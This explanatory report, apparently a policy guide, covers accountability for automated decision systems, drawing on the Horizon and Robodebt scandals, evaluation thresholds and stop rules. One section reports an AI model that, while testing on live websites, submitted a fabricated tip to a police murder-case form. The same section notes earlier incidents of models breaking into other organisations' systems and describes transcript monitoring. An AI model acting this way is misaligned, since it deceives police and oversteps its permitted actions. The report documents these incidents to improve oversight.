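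Staff at both companies knew about faults while the prosecutions continued. In 2010 they met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and warned in their notes that branches might use it to blame Horizon for later discrepancies. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing £74,609. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had known of bugs and failed to disclose them. Convicted subpostmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

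Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. So an entry under her name did not prove she had made it. The last row of the agency's table guards against this, as long as the people who can change the records can't also change the log.

Proving these things took 555 claimants and a High Court case. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. Nobody could have spent that much to dispute a shortfall of a few thousand pounds. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024 because individual appeals were taking too long.

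In July 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the human impact and compensation (*Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. He also concluded that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation continued to maintain that its data was accurate.

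Compensation has been slow. By October 2025 the schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that in June 2026 a committee of MPs was still pressing ministers to clear the remaining claims in one scheme and urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately". The benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes the department's slow progress in reviewing those cases.

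By mid-2026 the inquiry had still not published its fuller account of who was responsible. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, on the Post Office Scandal site, gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and called even that "deeply unlikely". Police were waiting for the report before recommending any criminal charges. In July the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's home page still presented the first volume, along with a progress update from Williams.

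### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this rule in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

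Part of the case for the change was that computers were becoming too common and too complex for someone to certify each one. The Commission also accepted that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data, but Horizon's false shortfalls fit neither description. A subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence, and she had trouble getting it without first showing that there might be a fault.

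The presumption can also lead people to misjudge probability. Suppose software produces 100,000 branch accounts. A bug creates a false shortfall in 20 of them, and theft causes a real one in another 20. The software is right 99.98% of the time, but half the shortfalls are false. Prosecutors see only the accounts with a shortfall, so they can infer very little from the software's overall reliability about whether the person in front of them is a thief. The same reasoning applies to the invented agency's appeals, because families who owe nothing have more reason to appeal than families who owe money.

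In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on reforming the presumption. Computer Weekly quoted the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warning against a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The call for evidence closed that April. In September 2026 the ministry's page was still labelled "Closed call for evidence", which suggests that the government had not published a response. The administration that issued the call had left office by then. The presumption therefore seems to remain in force despite the scandal that discredited it.

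An agency can create its own presumption that its calculations are correct, even without the courts. If its appeal form includes the question "Why is our calculation wrong?", the family has to disprove a calculation it may never have seen. The agency should instead have to show the payments it relied on and explain why they amount to a debt.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did more damage with simpler technology. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

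A simplified example shows why this creates false debts. Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$600 each fortnight. She then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, using the average cuts each of her 13 payments by A$450 and gives her a debt of A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

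Previously, officials tended to get pay records from employers before claiming such a debt. Robodebt moved that work to the recipients, who had to explain the mismatch online, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, or didn't reply because the letter had gone to an old address, the averaged figure could be treated as correct.

The government received repeated warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. In 2018 an outside law firm also raised serious doubts, and the department left the firm's advice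 in draft.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A federal judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in July 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department's advice. Holmes also criticised senior officials who had failed to act on the legal doubts. In a sealed chapter, she recommended that the authorities consider civil or criminal action against certain people.

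Robodebt's victims could often win an appeal, but winning changed nothing for anyone else. The invented agency could prevent this by requiring its director to act whenever it loses an appeal for a reason that could apply to other families. She would have 30 days to either contest the ruling or change the practice, and would have to record which she chose. The record would also make it harder for her to claim later that she hadn't been told.

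### A false tip to the police

When an AI agent acts on its own, the people affected may not realise that anything has happened, whereas subpostmasters and benefit recipients at least knew that someone was demanding money from them.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form with the message "I may have information regarding this case" and an invented sighting of someone near the scene, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

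Anthropic described the case two days later, along with others in which its models had acted on real websites without permission. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and rates them much less severe than earlier incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

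The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and complained that such incidents could affect city systems without the city's knowledge. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they noted that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and investigators.

Both accounts can be right. The tip did little harm, but only because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police officials did not explain why. Neither organisation had a check meant to catch false tips from AI models, so a slightly more convincing message might have wasted investigators' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

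A transcript of the model's actions had existed since July, so the delay came from how people searched the records. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts that month but concentrated on cybersecurity tests and looked first for severe incidents. Volume was also a problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one break-in. The company then scanned roughly 481 million, and a simple filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It published those results on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the tip.

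An organisation can't read everything its agents do, so it should list in advance the actions that someone must hear about the same day. For the invented agency, these would include any message to an employer, any demand and any change to a bank account. These actions are easier to search for than "misconduct", and listing them doesn't require guessing which incidents will turn out to be serious.

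Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case the company described. This test was necessary, but it was easy because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

### Rehearsing an appeal

The agency can measure its own delays before they affect any family. It creates a test claimant with a bank account that it controls, puts one wrong decision in her file and sends the repayment demand through its existing overpayment process. An outsider, perhaps a volunteer from a welfare advice charity, then appeals using only what a family would have: the letter, some payslips and a bank statement. The staff know that rehearsals take place but not which cases are rehearsals. Two officials who know which case is the test make sure that the debt never reaches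 a credit agency or a debt collector.

The agency starts a clock when the letter arrives and records three times:

1. **Discovery** is when someone at the agency writes down that the decision was wrong. An automatic acknowledgement of the appeal doesn't count.
2. **An answer** is when a named person correctly tells the outsider what went wrong. "Our records have been updated" doesn't count either.
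3. **Correction** is when the agency has withdrawn the demand, refunded any money and searched for other families with the same error.

Suppose the agency rehearses with a duplicate wage report, fixes what it finds and tries again with a different error.

| | First rehearsal | Second rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal reaches the right department | Day 9 | Day 2 |
| Discovery | Day 31 | Day 8 |
| Answer from a named person | Day 44 | Day 10 |
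| Correction | Day 58 | Day 13 |
| Money taken by then | One deduction | None |

In the first rehearsal, the letter gave only a general telephone number, and the helpline asked the outsider for payslips he had already sent. The appeals officer couldn't see what data the tool had used, so she waited two weeks for the developer. Deductions start on day 28, so the test claimant lost money before anyone at the agency noticed the mistake. For the second rehearsal, the letter lists the payments behind the debt, the appeals officer can open the decision record, and deductions stop as soon as someone appeals.

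The 28 days give the agency an objective standard, which is that it should correct an error before it takes the money. If it can't, it should delay the first deduction. Suspending deductions during an appeal also helps, but only people who appeal.

One rehearsal can reveal a broken step, but it isn't enough to establish how long appeals usually take. The agency should test several kinds of error, including deductions that continue after a debt is repaid, and use different outsiders to file the appeals. A charity's adviser will find the right form faster than most families, so at least one appeal should come from someone who has never dealt with the agency, and another from someone without internet access.

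In one rehearsal, nobody should appeal, because most people who receive a false demand may pay it without objecting. Only this rehearsal tests whether the agency would find the error without their help. If nobody has noticed the error after 90 days, the agency records the time to discovery as "more than 90 days" and adds random checks of demands that people have already paid.

### What logging costs

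Storage is the smallest cost. If each decision record takes two megabytes, 10,000 decisions a month fill only 20 gigabytes. Caseworkers' time costs more. At one minute per case, writing reasons for every decision would take 167 of their 800 hours a month, while writing them for 500 randomly chosen approvals would take about eight. The agency should therefore have its software record everything it can and ask caseworkers to write reasons only where these are likely to be useful.

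Storing wage returns and bank statements in the log also creates a second copy of families' private records, which staff can misuse and criminals can steal. The agency can limit this risk by logging only the lines that the tool and the caseworker used. For documents that stay in the main file, it can log a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters it. The agency can't recover the original document from the hash, so it still needs a copy of any figure that an employer might later correct.

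Keeping records long enough for people to challenge decisions can conflict with European data protection law, which bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Some subpostmasters needed evidence about accounts from more than a decade earlier. A sensible minimum is to keep records for the longest period in which a family could appeal or sue, and to suspend deletion for every case that resembles a known error.

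An organisation may also fear that its records will be used against it. In 2013, the barrister who had advised the Post Office about the engineer warned it again after hearing that someone had ordered minutes about Horizon's faults to be shredded. The agency can make it harder for anyone to destroy its records this way by sending a copy of the log's hashes to an outside body, such as its auditor, each night.

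Reviewers also have reason to worry, because a log of every file opened and every minute spent is workplace surveillance, and managers could turn it into the kind of speed scorecard that Cigna sent its doctors. If caseworkers expect this, some will leave bank statements open on the screen to look thorough, and the time records will lose their value. The agency could show line managers only team averages, allow an individual's log to be opened only to investigate a particular wrong decision, and let the caseworker see the same data. She may then want the log, since it could show that she had 4.8 minutes for the case and that nobody had shown her the bank statement.

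## Deciding whether to launch and when to stop

The invented agency now has the results of two trials, a table showing who answers for each failure, a list of questions for its lawyer and a rehearsed appeal. It still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to launch, and what would make it change its mind later. Governments and standards bodies publish instruments for such decisions, but an agency could complete most of them without finding out whether its caseworkers catch mistakes.

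### Instruments for a written assessment

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005. Medical device makers use human factors validation, a test of whether the intended users can operate a device safely.

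| Instrument | Reliance | Responsibility | Test with users? | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Training on automation bias; a log of overrides | Accountability for the system; a named decision-maker | Not required | Whether reviewers catch errors |
| Article 27 | A description of human oversight | Internal governance and complaints | Not required | Whether the oversight works |
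| NIST framework | Oversight processes and operators' proficiency | Defined roles, including who can switch a system off | Voluntary | A minimum result |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Foreseeable misuse and its effects on people | Who carries out and approves the assessment | Voluntary | A minimum result |
| Device validation | Errors in critical tasks | Very little | Required | Who answers for harm after launch |

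The Canadian questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final results. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions. Many would help the invented agency, including those about what would happen without the system, how badly it could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks, and whether the department has another way to work if the system fails. The department has to state whether it will train staff on automation bias and whether it will log overrides, but it doesn't have to report how many wrong recommendations its staff approve.

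The scoring also handles unknown answers badly on risk questions. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This sensibly denies it credit on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer than the department has reason to believe.

Mitigation can also lower the official impact level. Suppose the invented agency were Canadian and scored 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is level III, "high impact". If it also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the required 80%, it could deduct 15% from its risk score. The score would fall to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at level III but not at level II. The agency could therefore avoid that requirement partly by promising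 training that nobody had shown to work. Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so a department should check the current requirements for its level.

In the EU, the duty to assess fundamental rights covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of AI in credit and insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*). It would cover the invented agency from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 27* page says the assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight "according to the instructions for use". The developer writes those instructions, so the agency could mostly copy them. In similar cases, it may also rely on the developer's existing assessment. Relying on the developer makes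 sense for facts about the software, but the developer can't know how long the agency's caseworkers will have for each file.

A later version of *Article 27* lets deployers refer to relevant parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them. It also has the EU's AI Office prepare a questionnaire to simplify the work. Neither change adds a test of the human check.

NIST's framework addresses the launch decision more directly. Its recommended practices include determining whether a system achieves its purpose and should be deployed, and assigning responsibility for switching it off if it performs badly. However, organisations choose their own measures and thresholds. ISO/IEC 42005 helps them describe foreseeable misuse and decide who approves an assessment, but it is guidance and doesn't set a minimum catch rate.

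Only device validation requires a test with users. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends that at least 15 people from each distinct group of users try the finished design under realistic conditions. If a design flaw would trip up one user in five, a test with 15 people has about a 96% chance of revealing it. But 15 people are too few to measure precisely how often users catch wrong recommendations. If each reviewed ten deliberately planted errors and they caught 60% overall, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The test would also not measure reliance unless the manufacturer listed noticing a wrong recommendation as a critical task. The agency should also test the finished design with real users under realistic conditions, but with more people.

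Critics worry that checklists encourage people to assume that answering the questions makes a system ethical. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, defend their own checklist as a way to start a discussion and avoid forgetting an issue, but they do not use it to settle which issues matter in a given case. That seems the right role for checklists at the agency, too. They can show that nobody has thought about claimants without internet access, for example, but the decision to launch needs results.

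### What the largest companies disclose

Written assessments assume that organisations recognise the risk of overreliance. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unmitigated?* by searching public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Only six of the 100 largest companies acknowledged "overreliance & unsafe use", while 41 acknowledged discrimination. Even in the sectors that experts had rated extremely vulnerable to overreliance, only 13% of companies acknowledged it. The estimate for the 1,000 largest companies was 1.5% (confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%).

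The category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, so even fewer companies may have been thinking of employees who approve recommendations.

These figures measure what companies acknowledge in public, and a company may test its reviewers carefully without publishing anything. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk, so these documents don't show how many do anything about overreliance. The researchers emailed 178 companies to invite corrections, and 16 responded.

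Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting frameworks require companies to state which measure addresses which risk. They cite climate reporting as evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is harder to measure than emissions and easier to manipulate, since a company can plant obvious errors. Still, the invented agency could publish its caseworkers' catch rate each quarter and explain how it chose the errors. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from a statement that a human reviews every case.

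### Why thresholds come before results

A launch threshold is a result that the agency must reach before it uses the tool on real cases. The agency should write its thresholds down before the first trial, because by the time the results arrive it will have paid the developer and probably announced a launch date. The first trial alone produced overreliance rates of 70%, 60% and 26%, and caseworkers using the tool did better than the tool alone in the trial but not at the office's error rate. A manager who wanted to launch could pick the most favourable figure without saying anything false.

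Repeating a trial until it succeeds has a similar effect. Suppose caseworkers must catch half of the seeded errors to pass, and their true catch rate is 45%. Allowing for differences between caseworkers, they would have about an 11% chance of passing a single trial by luck. If the agency ran five trials and reported the best, the chance would rise to about 46%.

The written plan should state the measure, the minimum result, how the agency will calculate the margin of error, and how many times it may try again. The agency should give its auditor a copy before anyone opens a trial file. If the agency later discovers that it chose a poor threshold, it can change the threshold, but it should explain why and test the new one on new files.

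### Applying two thresholds

Suppose the agency sets two thresholds. Caseworkers must catch at least half of the seeded errors, and the trial must not show that caseworkers using the tool perform worse than the tool alone. To guard against a lucky result, the agency requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate to be at least 50%.

The figure of one half reflects how much harm the agency is prepared to let through and doesn't come from research. A clinic that gives radiation therapy should demand far more than half.

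The second design caught 240 of 400 seeded errors, or 60%. The agency's earlier calculation assumed a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between decisions by the same caseworker. A more cautious value of 0.2, with ten seeded errors for each of 40 caseworkers, gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The lower bound is then

60% − 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 2.8 ÷ 400) = 52%

The design would fail this threshold only if ρ were above about 0.37. The agency can check ρ by measuring how much its caseworkers' catch rates differ. The table uses a ρ of 0.2 throughout and treats the tool's 90% accuracy as exact.

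| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 30% (22% to 38%) | 60% (52% to 68%) |
| Passes the first threshold? | No | Yes |
| Expected accuracy in the office | 88.5% (85.6% to 91.4%) | 91.5% (88.5% to 94.5%) |
| Passes the second threshold? | Yes | Yes |

The first design passes the second threshold even though it would probably make the tool's results worse. Its interval includes 90%, so the trial hasn't shown it to be worse. As worded, the threshold is easier to pass with a small trial, because fewer caseworkers mean a wider interval, and a trial with five people would be very unlikely to fail.

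Drug researchers avoid this problem with a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they are willing to risk. If the agency allowed a margin of two percentage points, the lower end of the interval would have to be at least 88%. The second design would pass and the first would fail. With a margin of one point, both would fail, though the second would have passed if about 57 caseworkers had produced the same results. A two-point loss would mean 200 extra errors a month, so a careful agency would choose the smaller margin and borrow more caseworkers for the trial. Anyone who has already seen the table can choose a margin that gives the answer they want, so the margin also belongs in the written plan.

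### Conditions that accuracy can't replace

Good trial results don't help a family that can't get a false demand withdrawn. The agency should therefore set further conditions, each of which it must meet separately:

- Every failure in the responsibility table has a named person who knows about it, can act on it and must answer for it.
- The tool's owner has paused it on an ordinary working day without asking anyone's permission.
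- In a rehearsed appeal, the agency has corrected the error before the first deduction on day 28. The second rehearsal took 13 days.
- In a rehearsal without an appeal, the agency has found the error itself within 90 days.
- The caseworkers have the extra 167 hours a month that the second screen needs.

Combining these conditions into a total score would weaken them. Under the Canadian scheme, a department can miss 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still receive the full deduction. If the invented agency scored its conditions the same way, a detailed audit log could make up for an owner who had no power to stop the tool.

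### Four possible decisions

The agency can launch, redesign the review, remove the reviewer or abandon the tool. To compare these options, it needs to count false demands and missed overpayments separately. The table assumes that half of the tool's wrong recommendations are false demands and that caseworkers catch both kinds of error equally well. It also assumes that every correct recommendation they overturn is a demand for money the claimant owes.

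| Errors per 10,000 recommendations | False demands | Missed overpayments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| First design | 350 | 800 | 1,150 |
| Second design | 200 | 650 | 850 |

The second design makes the fewest errors and by far the fewest false demands, although it misses more overpayments than the tool alone. If it meets the other conditions, the agency has a good case for launching it, preferably on a small scale. If the agency started with 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations a month, a 20-minute check of every case would take 333 of the 800 hours. Before sending any letters, it could compare the caseworkers' usual decisions with these full checks to learn whether the trial had correctly predicted results in the office.

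**Redesign** suits the first design, because its failure had an identifiable cause that a new screen could address. If the current process makes many mistakes, they will continue during the redesign. Redesigning can also become a way to avoid admitting failure. The plan should limit the number of attempts.

**The agency could remove the reviewer.** The tool alone makes fewer total errors than the first design. But the first design prevents 150 false demands while missing 300 more overpayments, so it is still better if a false demand does more than twice as much harm as a missed overpayment. *TechDispatch* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that adding a human doesn't guarantee better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability. An agency that removes an ineffective reviewer at least has to defend an automated decision openly.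 The law may forbid removing the reviewer for demands, but the case for doing so is stronger when the tool recommends leaving a payment alone, since an official can reopen the file later.

**Abandoning the tool** could harm fewer families, even though caseworkers alone would get about 2,500 of the same 10,000 cases wrong. Without the tool, the agency might never open most of those files, and a family whose file stays closed won't receive a false demand. Suppose caseworkers used to investigate 400 cases a month and got 25% of them wrong. Even if all of those mistakes were false demands, they would have harmed 100 families a month. The second design is much more accurate per case but would harm 200. The agency should therefore compare the tool with what caseworkers actually did before, and ask whether the additional debts collected justify the additional false demands.

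### Checks after launch

The agency should keep planting five wrong recommendations a month for each caseworker. It should also have caseworkers decide some files without the tool. Old files work well for this if two officials have already established the right answer. If each caseworker decided ten such files a quarter, at 20 minutes each, the 400 decisions would take about 133 hours. If accuracy fell below the original 75% on equally difficult files, with the same time allowed as in the first test, that would suggest caseworkers were losing their skills.

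The third check is the number of appeals that claimants win. If the agency normally loses ten a month, a fall to five could mean that it is sending half as many false demands, or that a new letter has made the appeal process harder to understand. The agency should report successful appeals as a share of all demands, alongside the results of its random checks on demands that people have paid.

Many organisations will also look at the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, because it is easy to calculate. But a low rate may mean either that the tool is rarely wrong or that reviewers often accept its recommendations without checking them.

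| Per 10,000 recommendations | Good tool, careful reviewer | Weaker tool, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 90 | 100 |
| Right ones overridden | 99 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Errors left | 109 | 990 |

Both offices report an override rate of 1.9%, but the second leaves nine times as many errors uncorrected. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

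Overrides are more useful when someone examines them one by one. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use these records to find and correct problems. If caseworkers at the invented agency suddenly overrode many recommendations about one employer, the overrides could reveal a payroll error within days. But an override log can't reveal errors that caseworkers approved, so the planted errors are still necessary.

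### Whether reviewers lose their skills

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

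The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have changed too. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to about 1,380 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. The detection rate in examinations with AI was about 25%, also below the original 28.4%. Lost skill alone wouldn't easily explain that if the AI helped as intended, so the patients or working conditions may also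 have differed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off because they had become used to its prompts. A refresher course might not fix that, but regular work without the tool could. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the fall would last.

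The six-point fall therefore doesn't establish that AI makes professionals worse or predict what would happen in a benefits office, but it is a good reason to measure how well caseworkers perform without the tool. The agency could improve on the study's design by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers first and testing both groups every quarter on the same files, without the tool. If both groups got worse, the tool probably wouldn't be the cause.

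### Stop rules

A stop rule is a condition, written before launch, that requires a named person to suspend some or all use of the tool. Without one, people have to debate after each piece of bad news whether it is serious enough to justify a suspension. Robodebt continued for years after its first legal warnings, partly because none of them triggered an automatic suspension.

| Trigger | What stops | Who may stop it |
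|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors two months running | Every demand that hasn't had a 20-minute check | The head of reviews or the auditor |
| Random checks find 20 errors in 200 files with regular salaries, when six is normal | Recommendations on regular salaries | The head of reviews |
| The agency loses an appeal for a reason that could apply to other families | Demands and deductions of that kind | The appeals officer |
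| The developer changes the model before anyone has tested the new version | All recommendations | The tool's owner |
| A caseworker sees the same unexplained error in several files | Similar demands, for two working days | Any caseworker |

The first rule requires two bad months because one could easily be chance. If caseworkers really catch 60% of errors, they have about a 1.6% chance of catching fewer than half of the 200 planted in a month. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is about one in six. Staff who had seen several needless stops might begin to ignore the rule, as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false. Waiting for a second month lets a real fall in the catch rate last longer, so someone should still investigate after the first bad month.

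The person who notices a problem should be able to stop the tool without permission from someone who has a target to meet. Only the director should be able to approve a restart, after seeing evidence that the cause is gone, and she should send her reasons to the auditor. Restarting should be harder than stopping because running the tool when it should be stopped does more harm than pausing it needlessly. After a needless pause of two weeks, the agency can still collect most of the debts it is owed. If the tool runs for two weeks when it should have been stopped, about 100 more families will receive false demands, even at the second trial's catch rate, and some will borrow to pay them.

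Managers must not count a stop against the person who ordered it, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The director may overrule a stop, but only in writing and under her own name.

A stop must also cover demands that the agency has already sent. If the agency blocks new letters but the payments team keeps taking money, the families with the known error gain nothing. The agency should suspend those deductions, write to the families and refund anything it shouldn't have taken.

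Meanwhile, caseworkers have to work without the tool. They can fully check only about 2,400 cases a month, so the agency must decide beforehand which cases to check first and which will have to wait. If the quarterly tests show that accuracy without the tool has fallen well below 75%, the agency should give caseworkers more practice before it needs this fallback.
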